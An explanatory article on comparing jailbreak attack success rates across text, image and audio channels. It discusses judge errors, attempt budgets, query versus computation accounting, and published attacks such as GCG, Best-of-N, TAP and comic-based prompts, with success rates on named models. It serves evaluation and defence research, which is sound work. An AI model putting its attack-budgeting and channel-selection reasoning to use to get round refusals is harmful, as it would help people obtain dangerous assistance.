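# Comparing jailbreak strength fairly across text, image and audio inputs

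## What does it mean to call one input channel weaker than another?

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model comply with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The models targeted are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them to refuse requests for help with, say, poisoning or fraud, commonly by collecting ratings of sample responses and adjusting the model towards the highly rated ones. This training works fairly well against plainly worded requests, but less well against people who search for wording it missed.

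Most leading models now accept images as well as typed text, and many accept speech. Each kind of input that can carry an attack (typed text, an image, audio) is a channel. Developers have often added image and audio input to a model already trained to refuse typed requests, so the refusals may not extend to the newer channels. Researchers have tested this by attacking models through different channels, and their papers often name one as the weak channel. A developer who acts on such a finding will shift safety training and filtering towards that channel, and will misdirect that effort if the finding meant something else.

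Researchers usually measure the strength of an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which a judge finds that the attack worked. They apply the attack to each request on a fixed list, send the results to the model and give every response to the judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge is only a stand-in, and often a poor one, for the study's definition of success. A judge that accepts vague partial answers will report a higher ASR than a strict judge on the same responses. The ASR also depends on the number of attempts. One-shot ASR gives each request a single try, while ASR@B counts a request as broken if any of up to B target calls (responses from the model under attack) works. On a list of 50 requests, ASR@100 can therefore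 involve 5,000 responses.

### How pictures and sound reach a language model

A language model computes on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Typed text becomes vectors in just two steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model then looks up each token's vector in a table. Qwen3.5-Omni, a recent Alibaba model that takes text, images, audio and video together, has a vocabulary of 250,000 entries, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026).

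Pixels and sound waves have no such table, so a separate network called an encoder computes vectors from the raw signal. Qwen3.5-Omni converts a recording to 16,000 samples per second and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Its audio encoder then condenses these measurements into vectors that each cover about 160 milliseconds of sound, so a ten-second spoken request becomes a little over sixty vectors. A vision encoder computes the vectors for images.

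The vectors from all the channels then form one sequence, which the same language model processes. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make audio vectors compatible with text vectors, using an earlier Qwen model as an example. The audio encoder produces vectors of the same length as the text vectors, and placeholder tokens reserve their positions in the sequence. Training typically begins with the language model frozen. Only the encoder and its connecting layers change, and they learn to map spoken words to regions of the vector space that the model already handles. A second stage trains everything together. If a spoken request ends up close to its typed version in that space, a refusal learned on typed text has a good chance of carrying over to speech, though nothing in the design guarantees it.

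As Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *JALMBench*, some audio models instead convert the recording into discrete audio tokens, symbols from a finite set that enter the model much as text tokens do. This matters to an attacker because a slight change to the waveform either changes a token or has no effect on the input the model receives, whereas a continuous encoder turns it into a slight change in the vectors.

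Older voice systems used a chain of separate models. The original ChatGPT Voice had three, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a response to the transcript, and a third read the response aloud. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, note that such chains ignored cues such as tone and pacing. The language model received only words. A spoken attack on such a system is either a text jailbreak that survives transcription or a trick that makes the transcriber write down different words, so it would be odd to call the language model itself weak to audio.

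In newer products, a channel also includes whatever the company has built around the model. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, handled all its inputs in a single network, but the company also ran a moderation model over transcripts of incoming and outgoing audio. GPT-Live, the voice system that OpenAI launched in July 2026, passes harder questions to a separate model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), this delegated work reflects the safety training of whichever model does it, and automatic checks on the conversation can interrupt a response or end the call. A success rate for "audio" on such a product therefore measures the voice model, the model behind it and the checks together. OpenAI's own testers attacked GPT-Live with the surrounding safeguards switched off, which is a narrower test of the model's training.

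An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which let the attacker compute gradients. A gradient shows which way to nudge each pixel or sound sample to make a harmful response slightly more likely, and a program can repeat this step thousands of times. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs, as an ordinary customer of a commercial model does. Transfer falls between the two, because the attacker prepares an input on a surrogate model they control and hopes it also works on the target.

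### Three readings of "weaker"

Published studies disagree about which input channel is weaker. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, called visual input "a weak link", while Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that image attacks consistently succeeded less often than text attacks on the same model. In their 2025 benchmark, Peng and colleagues found that plain harmful requests succeeded 21.5% of the time when spoken and 17.0% when typed, averaged over 12 audio models. Chen and colleagues then found that text attacks were the strongest on five models that accept both text and audio. The models tested in 2023 and 2024 are no longer current, but results on newer models don't settle the question. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, ran 363 scenarios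 with and without an image on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and found attack success rates of 24.4% with the image and 26.0% without.

Much of the conflict arises because the teams mean different things by "weak". In the plainest sense, a channel is weaker if the same request, with no attack added, gets through more often. This measures how well refusals carry over from one channel to another. Peng and colleagues compared spoken and typed requests in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a similar test, for which the company converted its typed safety tests into synthetic speech. GPT-4o's responses were "not unsafe" in 95% of typed cases and 93% of spoken ones, a small gap, though the model is now old. A low rate can mislead, because a model that misunderstands a spoken request cannot carry it out. Peng and colleagues attribute the low audio rates of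 two older models to poor understanding of speech, and this kind of protection will disappear as models get better at understanding it.

Someone deciding how to defend a deployed system usually wants to know how far a competent attacker would get with a given amount of effort. In that sense, the weaker channel is the one where the best known attack succeeds more often for the same effort. The finding of Chen and colleagues comes closest to this, since they compared several published text attacks with several published audio attacks. But they describe the methods for attacking text as far more mature than those for audio, so a low success rate for audio may reflect how few people have worked on it. The ranking can change when somebody publishes a better attack, even if the models stay the same.

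The remaining reading ignores the attacker's skill and concerns only whether a successful input exists in the channel, even if no one has found it. Qi and colleagues' phrase leans this way, because part of their case rests on the nature of images as inputs rather than on a count of successes. One working input proves that such inputs exist, but any number of failures leaves two explanations open. When the text attacks of the time had limited success on chat models, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) pointed out that the models might be robust or the attacks might be too weak to tell. To separate these explanations, the paper built test cases with known answers. It first used brute force to find prompts that made a model produce a chosen rare string, then ran the attacks over the same set of possible prompts. An attack that fails such a test has missed an input known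 to exist, so its failures elsewhere are little evidence of the model's robustness.

Saying that a jailbreak exists for an input channel also requires a threshold for how often it must succeed. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so almost any input has a tiny chance of producing almost any response. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful jailbreaks to the model again, only about one response in five was harmful.

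An invented example shows how much the three readings can differ. Suppose a team tests one model on 100 harmful requests. Suppose also that an oracle could report, for each request and channel, whether any input would make the model comply on most tries. Each number is how many of the 100 requests were broken.

| Channel | Plain request, one try | Best known attack, up to 100 target calls | A working input exists |
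|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 2 | 70 | 85 |
| Image | 4 | 40 | 100 |
| Audio | 9 | 55 | 75 |

Audio is the weakest channel by the first column, text by the second and images by the third. All three columns are correct, and each result has a plausible explanation. The developer did most of the refusal training on typed requests, so plain spoken requests get past the model's refusals slightly more often. Attackers have spent years on text and have good tools for it. Images can be altered in so many ways that a working image exists for every request, but nobody has an efficient way to find most of them.

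The second column also depends on how many calls the attacker can make. If the limit were 10,000 calls per request instead of 100, the text attack might rise from 70 to 72 and the image attack from 40 to 75. Images would then be the weaker channel under the same reading, with the same model and the same two attacks. A claim of the second kind therefore has to include the call budget.

### What the attacker has to spend

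Budgets have several parts, and studies differ in how many they report. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attacker's constraints, resources and information as part of what defines the quantity a success rate estimates, so two rates obtained under different conditions may estimate different things. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, a survey of attacks on audio and video models, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) judge an attack by its success rate, how hard it is for people to notice, and the computation, time and other resources it requires. To compare channels, studies have to equalize, or at least state, four resources: access, computation, queries and perceptibility.

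An attacker's access includes which channels are open and which safeguards are running, as well as whether the attack is white-box or black-box. Somebody talking to a voice assistant may have no way to type, and would then be unable to use an attack that needs a typed instruction alongside the recording. Hughes and colleagues turned off an optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same. That choice is defensible, but it means their attack success rates on those models don't measure the filtered service. If a study attacks images with full gradients and text with black-box prompts, its results reflect the difference in access as much as the difference in channel.

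Computation is the processing the attacker does to prepare the input, on their own machines or rented ones. It can be large even when the target receives only one input. In tests by Peng and colleagues, audio attacks reached success rates of around 40% within ten seconds of processing per request, while rates above 60% typically took at least 100 seconds. Two attacks with equal success rates may differ tenfold in the computation needed to prepare them.

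Queries, or calls to the target model, should be counted separately from computing power because the company that runs the model can limit or watch them, whereas an attacker can simply buy more computing power. Extra queries often raise the success rate a great deal. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, Hughes and colleagues broke 0.6% of requests by asking once in plain text, 41% with 100 randomly altered versions of each request, and 78% with 10,000. A ten-point gap in success rate between two channels therefore means little if one of them got ten times as many tries.

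Perceptibility is how noticeable the attacker's change is to a person. Researchers often limit it by capping how much any pixel in an image may change, or the size of the noise added to audio. Typed text has no obvious equivalent, because any changed letter is visible. The limit matters when an attacker plants an altered picture for someone else to upload, but not when people jailbreak a chatbot from their own keyboard, because they have nobody to hide the change from. Capping the image attack but not the text attack therefore puts the image attack at a disadvantage for a reason that may not apply.

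Even when attackers have equal resources, a comparison can mislead if the new attack is tested against a weak baseline. The strength of the baseline is therefore a fifth condition, though it concerns the study's design rather than the attacker's resources. Almost any audio attack will beat a plain spoken request, because models refuse most of those. A harder test is the spoken text attack, which uses a text-to-speech program to turn a jailbreak written for text into a recording. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier work on audio had largely overlooked this option. If an attack designed for sound succeeds on 60 requests in 100 and a text jailbreak read aloud succeeds on 65 with the same resources, the first result is not evidence that sound itself gives the attacker an advantage.

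## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Even with equal resources and a strong baseline, two attack success rates may not be comparable. Researchers test an attack on perhaps a hundred requests to draw conclusions about other requests and attempts, so the rate they report is an estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors take those figures as evidence about future patients, but they would reject a comparison of two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak studies often compare rates that are just as mismatched.

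An attack success rate estimates a quantity called its estimand. The estimand depends on the attacker's conditions, the success criterion (which responses count as harmful compliance), and the distribution of requests that the test list represents. It also depends on how researchers turn several attempts at one request into a single success or failure.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. First, the estimands must be comparable, so that a real difference between them would bear on the claim. Second, each rate must validly measure its estimand, which requires test requests that represent the intended population and a judge that applies the intended criterion. A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct a failure to meet either condition.

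### One response against the best of 392

Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B Chat, an old Meta model. The paper's attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for this attack, against 0.31 for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps on each request and generated one response with the final string. For their own attack, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge.

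Choosing the best of 392 responses is nearly the same as checking whether any of them worked. If each response has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1% of the time would therefore succeed at least once in 392 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. The same request would almost always count as a failure for an attack scored on one attempt and a success for an attack scored on the best of 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the strings GCG produced during its search and count a success if any of them worked.

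They also reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes word choice more random), but the share of requests broken at least once in 49 attempts climbed as the temperature rose. Suppose that at a low temperature, one request works 40% of the time and another never does, while at a high temperature they work 30% and 10% of the time. The average is 20% in both cases, but 49 attempts at each request will almost certainly break only the first at the low temperature and both at the high one. Two channels with equal one-shot rates can differ in the same way if successes in one of them are spread over more requests.

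Allowing repeated attempts also raises the baseline that a new attack has to beat, because plain requests succeed more often when they are repeated. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 attempts per request but the plain request only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0, they reached a success rate of 0.83. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others stayed below 0.6. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges. Many of the 160 requests were also barely harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and complying with only one of the ten about political activities would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Still, a study that gives an image or audio attack 50 attempts should give the plain request 50 as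 well.

The number of attempts can reverse a ranking of channels on newer models too. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that hide part of a request in the context of a picture, and similar attacks that use the context of a sentence. With one attempt on Claude Haiku 4.5, the text attack succeeded on 6.1% of requests and an image attack on 3.6%. With up to five attempts, the text attack reached 8.1% and the image attack 12.9%. The text attack seems to have worked nearly every time on a few requests, while the image attack worked occasionally on a larger number. On Qwen3-VL-32B, an Alibaba model, a related image attack was behind the text attack with one attempt (28.1% against 35.6%) and ahead with up to five (41.1% against 39.0%), though these gaps are small.

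### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose now that the estimands do match. The judge can still distort the comparison. Let α be the true one-shot success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The expected result is then

expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 0.5, and a judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.60 for one model and 0.46 for the other. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first model's responses (0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60), and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second's (0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46). The arithmetic is the same for one model attacked through two channels, so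 a judge that is equally accurate on both could create a 14-point gap between them.

Real judges can be much worse than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 responses. Its figures imply that the humans found about 45% of the responses harmful, while one judge would have given a success rate of about 53% and another about 3%. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a judge marked 54.9% of responses as successful attacks. Human annotators found that 25.9% of all responses were false positives and 0.7% were missed successes, which puts the true rate near 30%. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% versus 40%), while a judge based on ChatGPT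 gave Haiku the higher rate (64% versus 36%).

Researchers can correct for errors they have measured by solving the formula for the true rate, which gives α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). To compare channels this way, they need human labels for a sample of responses from each channel, because error rates measured on typed requests may not hold for spoken ones.

This correction applies to one-shot rates. When an attack gets many attempts, false positives accumulate. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses and its errors are independent, then after 100 attempts it would report a break on about 63% of the requests that the attack never broke. The resampling result of 0.83 may include some such errors, and so may the results of any image or audio attack that relies on many attempts.

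### Why errors may differ between channels

A judge's error rate depends partly on what the failed responses look like, which can vary between text, image and audio inputs. A plain typed request usually gets a refusal or an answer. A model that mishears a recording may answer a different question, and a model that receives a picture may describe it. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani found that Audio Flamingo 3, a model built to analyze sound, tended to describe spoken requests instead of responding to them. They had it transcribe each recording and then respond to the transcript, so its results come from a different setup than the other eight models' results.

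Ceccatelli and colleagues studied spoken requests that mix two languages. Their judge sorted the responses into refusals, off-topic replies and successful jailbreaks, and two people labeled 180 of them by hand. The judge agreed with the human labels 92.2% of the time when the speech mixed English with another language, but only 76.7% when neither language was English. The two people also agreed with each other least often in that second group (84.4%), so part of the problem is that the responses were hard to classify. Almost all the disagreement was between off-topic replies and jailbreaks. Ceccatelli and colleagues find it reassuring that the judge and the annotators rarely confused refusals with jailbreaks, but this is only partly reassuring for a success rate, which counts off-topic replies as failures and jailbreaks as successes. Off-topic replies were also more common when neither language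 was English, at 9.3% of responses compared with 2.0% for single-language speech.

Images raise the same difficulty. Azulay and colleagues used three models as judges, and all three agreed in 84.3% of cases. Of the disagreements, 35.4% were over whether a response was a misunderstanding or full compliance, and only 3.8% were over whether it was a refusal or compliance. One of their attacks hides parts of the request in riddles. When they moved the riddles from text to pictures, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's responses labelled as misunderstandings rose from 25% to 60%, and full compliance fell from 40.4% to 13.9%. The image version therefore produced many more responses of the type that is hard to tell from compliance.

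In human checks of audio model responses, automated judges overcounted successful attacks in some studies and undercounted them in others. *SARSteer* (2025) reports a human check of 500 responses in which the judge wrongly flagged 43 as harmful and missed three harmful ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for instance by explaining how to prevent the harm. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025), three volunteers found more successes than Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, by up to 4.5 percentage points. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025) used the same classifier and found that its rate of missed harmful responses ranged from 0% to 8% depending on the language spoken. With 50 labeled responses per language, 8% is about four responses. Because these checks involved different models and judges, they can't be used to estimate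 how one judge's errors change when the same request moves from text to speech.

Attack success rates also depend on whether they include inputs the model misunderstood. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that take images and audio, computes success rates only over responses that show the model understood the input. Suppose a model understands all of 100 typed requests and complies with 20, but understands only 40 of the same requests as images and complies with 12. The ordinary success rates are 20% for text and 12% for images, while the rates among understood requests are 20% and 30%. The ordinary rate better measures what an attacker can get from the model today. The rate among understood requests comes closer to measuring how well refusals carry over to images, but those 40 requests may not be typical, so it would be fairer to compare them with the typed versions of the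 same 40.

### What has to match across channels

A cross-channel comparison should use the same requests, success criterion, number of attempts, decoding settings and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), although some of these are harder to match than they look.

Converting a request between text, image and audio can change it. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) found that spoken requests succeeded more often than typed ones even on FunAudioLLM, which transcribes speech before passing it to its language model. The transcription may therefore have altered the wording. Long jailbreaks may also not fit in an audio input, because some speech encoders accept only about 30 seconds.

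The attack may change along with the input type. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compared a text jailbreak with what it calls an enhanced audio version. On one set of requests to GPT-4o Realtime, the success rate was 44.4% with text and 57.9% with audio. The paper concludes that audio models are systematically more susceptible to harmful instructions in speech. But the enhancement could have caused the gain, and on Qwen2.5-Omni the audio version did slightly worse than the text.

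The success criterion can change within a paper. In their main text, Azulay and colleagues count only full compliance as a success, but in their appendix on one image attack they also count partial compliance. That attack is the one that outperformed text on Claude Haiku 4.5, so part of its lead may come from the looser criterion.

Decoding settings and the number of attempts both have to match across channels. At a temperature near zero, a model gives almost the same response every time, so five attempts have little more chance of success than one, whereas at a high temperature they have much more. System prompts can be hard to match because some models don't accept them. Ceccatelli and colleagues gave most of their models the same system prompt, but for Voxtral, an audio model from Mistral, they had to put it in the user's message.

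The procedure can differ between channels. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need different tests based on one definition. Similarly, a judge may need a translation or a transcript to apply the same criterion to spoken requests.

### Comics against typed jailbreaks

Giving one attack more attempts than another can change which one appears stronger. Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, placed harmful requests inside short comics and asked 20 models to complete the story. They report that comics had the highest success rate on most of the models. But each request had up to five comic versions, about four on average, and the attack counted as successful if any version worked. The typed jailbreak they used for comparison got one attempt.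 On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the typed jailbreak succeeded on 86.0% of requests, the best single comic format on 75.0%, and the comics together on 90.0%. The comics' lead on that model therefore depends on the extra attempts. Extra attempts do not explain every result, since the best single format still beat the typed attacks on roughly half of the models.

Tan and colleagues also ran a better-matched test on three smaller models. They sent the reworded requests as plain text, then as typed descriptions of the comic panels, and then as the comics themselves, using the same number of versions of each request in every format. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded, and includes results for the original plain requests for comparison.

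| Model | Plain text, one version | Plain text, up to five versions | Typed story, up to five versions | Comic, up to five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.5 | 43.0 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 23.0 | 39.0 | 65.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.0 | 14.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |

Adding extra versions of the plain-text prompts raised the plain-text success rate by 16 to 24 points on the first two models and nearly tripled it on the third. Comics still did far better than plain text with the same number of versions. Most of that advantage remained when the story was typed, and on Gemma the typed story did better than the comic. Tan and colleagues therefore attribute the weakness mainly to the storytelling and, on some models, partly to the picture.

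Judge errors also make the comparison less certain. In a human check of responses to harmful requests, the combined verdict of Tan and colleagues' three judges had a false positive rate of 10.0% and missed 18.3% of the harmful responses. They report these error rates only for all the attacks together, so the rates for text and comics may differ. A modest difference could explain the 2.5-point gap on Qwen2.5-VL, but is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap on Llama.

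## How should queries and computation be counted across channels?

The comics and the typed jailbreaks differed in the number of prompts sent to the model, which is easy to count. Other attacks do much of their computation before the target receives anything. Some use a second language model to write and rewrite the prompt, and some search for hours on the attacker's own hardware. Researchers disagree about whether to measure the attacker's budget in calls to the target model or in computation for the whole attack. They have considered almost only text attacks, and images and audio make the choice harder.

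### Counting calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives every attack the same maximum number of target calls, B. For each harmful request, the attack keeps sending prompts until the judge accepts a response or the calls run out. The paper reports ASR@B, the share of requests broken within B calls, and the average number of target calls per request, counting B calls for any request the attack never breaks. Suppose B is 100 and an attack breaks one request on its 4th call, breaks another on its 16th and never breaks a third. Its ASR@100 is 67%, and its average is (4 + 16 + 100) / 3 = 40 calls.

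Each response the target generates counts as one call, including refusals, blocked responses and responses the attack collects while warming up. Ten responses returned in one batch count as ten calls. He et al. separately count attacker calls, which are responses from the language model that some attacks use to write their prompts. Neither total includes calls to the judge or to any filter that screens the prompts.

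They give three reasons for putting target calls first. Every black-box attack has to call the target, but only some use an attacker model or gradients. Anyone can count the calls, even on a closed commercial model. And companies limit them by capping request rates and by warning or suspending accounts that keep sending harmful requests.

The number of calls allowed can decide which attack looks stronger. He et al. tested 11 published attacks, including TAP, in which an attacker model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, and Best-of-N, which sends randomly altered versions of the request. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (2024), TAP succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests within 5 calls, against 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, TAP reached 91.5% and Best-of-N 96.0%. That lead is only nine requests, but Best-of-N also overtook TAP on average across five models and a different list of requests,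 where the two tied at 30 calls and Best-of-N led by 78.6% to 71.6% at 100.

On newer models, the curves may cross only after far more calls, if at all. He and colleagues stopped at 20 calls on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at which point TAP had an average success rate of 35.0% and Best-of-N 7.0%. The ranking of image and text attacks can also change with the budget, as it did in tests by Azulay and colleagues, so a study that compares channels should report ASR@B for a range of budgets.

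An attack can often make fewer calls to the target model by making more calls to an attacker model. To succeed on 60% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call per request but an average of 17.46 attacker calls, because it may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it. PAIR, whose attacker model revises the prompt after seeing each response, needed up to 13 target calls and an average of 7.14 attacker calls. PAIR is cheaper when the attacker model is the main expense, but ReNeLLM is the better choice for someone worried about losing their account, because it makes fewer target calls.

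The effectiveness of an attacker call also depends on which model makes it. When He and colleagues replaced one attacker model with another of about the same size, the average success rate of an attack called AutoDAN rose from 27.7% to 49.0% on one list of requests. A study that uses a strong model to write its image attacks and a weak one to write its text attacks would favor images, even with equal numbers of attacker calls.

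All of these tests used text, so applying the method to other channels extends it beyond what was tested. Calls to the target can be counted the same way, since a response to a picture or a recording is still one response. The attacker's count needs new entries for programs that aren't language models. A spoken text attack runs a text-to-speech program for each new version of the request, and an image attack may run an image generator. He and colleagues also leave out conversations of several turns, which are the normal way to use a voice assistant.

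### Counting computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that a fixed number of queries treats all attacks as equally costly. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. When a language model processes a sequence of tokens once,

FLOPs ≈ 2 × tokens × parameters,

where the parameters are the numbers that training sets, including the weights. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, use the same estimate. Both teams add up the work of every model that takes part in the attack. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass through the network, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass.

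By this formula, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.4 trillion FLOPs to process 100 tokens. One step of GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a request, computes a gradient and then tests 128 candidate strings. Ehghaghi and colleagues count this as 131 forward passes, which would be about 183 trillion FLOPs for this model at 100 tokens each. Writing a 250-token response takes only about 3.5 trillion. Yet in their experiments, a GCG step and a single try with a ready-made template each used one query.

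On Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model, GCG broke 73% of requests within ten queries, while an attack that picks at random from eight templates broke 94%. The gap in computation is much larger. To break half of the requests, GCG needed an average of 399.7 trillion FLOPs per request, more than seventeen times the 22.8 trillion that the template attack needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs to running time because the FLOP count does not depend on the hardware, and anyone who knows the hardware can convert it into energy, hours or money.

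He and colleagues answer that outsiders cannot compute this total for closed models, because developers seldom publish parameter counts. They add that attacks using equal computation can differ greatly in how visible they are to the target's owner. In the example above, one GCG step takes about as much computation as 50 template responses. The GCG attacker does nearly all of that work in private and sends one prompt, while the template attacker sends 50 prompts, any of which the company could notice.

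An attack's FLOP total also grows with the size of the target model. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break half of the requests on Qwen2.5-7B as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so by the formula, processing each token takes about 15 times as much computation. Much of its apparent robustness may therefore be due to its size. This problem does not arise when a study compares channels on one model.

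Even teams that count computation disagree about what a high total means. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defense could protect a model by increasing the computation an attack needs, as well as by making the attack fail. Boreiko and colleagues are more skeptical. They adapted an attack on Llama 2 to get past two kinds of filter that reject unnatural text. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests with either filter, but the median computation was 5.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs with one and 2.34 × 10¹⁷ with the other. They think the filter that took more computation to defeat gives a false sense of security, since an attacker with enough hardware succeeds just as often. If image attacks needed four times as much computation as text attacks, the same dispute would arise over whether the image channel was more resistant or just slower to attack.

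The unit should depend on the attacker's access. Queries to the target are the right unit for someone attacking a commercial service, and computation is the right unit for someone who runs the model on their own machine and can query it as often as they like. A transfer attack needs both counts, because the attacker uses computation to prepare it on a surrogate model and queries to try it on the target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared GCG strings on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and sent them to Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests with ten queries. The preparation took little computation because the surrogate was small.

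### The same request in tokens and dollars

Both methods are harder to apply across channels, because a model may represent the same content with very different numbers of tokens in each. *AudioJailbreak* gives token counts for four text jailbreaks and for recordings of the same words, and the recordings took between eight and ten times as many tokens. The shortest jailbreak averaged 118 tokens as text and 1,175 as a 41-second recording, while the longest averaged 497 as text and 4,082 as speech.

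This ratio depends on the model as well as the channel. *AudioJailbreak* gives these counts when discussing SpeechGPT, an early model that turns sound into discrete tokens. Qwen3.5-Omni, which uses one vector for every 160 milliseconds of audio, would represent the same 41 seconds with about 256 vectors, only around twice the length of the text in tokens.

On a given model, reading ten times as many input tokens takes roughly ten times as much computation. A full count would also include the image or audio encoder, which has its own parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues leave multimodal attacks to future work, so these are extrapolations from their formula.

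Gradient attacks can reverse the difference. GCG tests 128 candidates at each step because text can only change by whole tokens. A simple attack on pixels or sound samples can follow the gradient directly, so each step takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Even if an image takes ten times as many tokens as the text, a step on the image is equivalent to 30 passes over the text, while a GCG step is equivalent to 131. If a study allowed 500 steps in each channel, the text attack would get more than four times as much computation as the image attack.

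Channels can also differ in price, since a company can charge different rates for different kinds of input. As a hypothetical example, suppose a request takes 100 tokens as text, 500 as an image and 1,000 as audio, and the model always replies with 250 tokens of text. If the company charges $1 per million tokens for text and image input, $10 per million for audio input and $4 per million for replies, one call costs $0.0011 with text, $0.0015 with an image and $0.011 with audio.

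The table shows how many calls per request each budget allows. The percentages are what the success rates would be if every call in every channel had an independent 1% chance of working.

| Budget per request | Typed text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 calls | 300 calls (95%) | 300 calls (95%) | 300 calls (95%) |
| 105,000 tokens | 300 calls (95%) | 140 calls (76%) | 84 calls (57%) |
| $0.33 | 300 calls (95%) | 220 calls (89%) | 30 calls (26%) |

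The three attacks are equally effective per call, yet the success rate for audio is 95%, 57% or 26% depending on the budget. In the middle row, the attacks also use equal computation, not counting the encoders. With an audio encoder as compact as Qwen3.5-Omni's, the same token budget would allow more than 220 audio calls instead of 84, with the same spoken words.

Thirty-three cents is not much to pay for one harmful answer, so a company's limits on calls would probably stop this attacker before the cost did. The cost matters more to someone who wants answers to thousands of requests. It also matters to researchers, who may run fewer audio attempts because audio costs more. A study can fix the number of target calls and also report tokens and dollars, which avoids having to choose a single unit.

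### New versions or repeated responses

The computation needed to read the input can also change the best way to run an attack. In Best-of-N, the attacker usually collects one response to each altered version of a request, but could collect several. Biroli (2026) worked out the best way to divide a budget between new versions and repeated responses in *Escaping Alignment*.

If every response costs the same and reading is free, the attacker should use a new version each time. Some versions have a much better chance than others, and repeated responses to a bad version are mostly wasted. But reading takes computation. The model has to process each new version from the beginning, whereas it can store that work and reuse it to write further responses to the same version. With N versions and M responses to each, the total cost is

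N × (r + M),

where r is the cost of reading one input, measured in responses. If r is 2, reading a version costs as much as writing two responses to it.

Biroli calculated the best M from measurements on Qwen2.5-3B, a small text model. It is 1.3 responses per version when r is 0.1, 2.6 when r is 0.4, 4.3 when r is 1, 6.2 when r is 2, and 9.1 when r is 4. In the hypothetical example above, r is 0.4 for text (100 tokens to read and 250 to write), 2 for images and 4 for audio. If these results held for every channel, the attacker should collect two or three responses per version with text, about six with images and about nine with audio.

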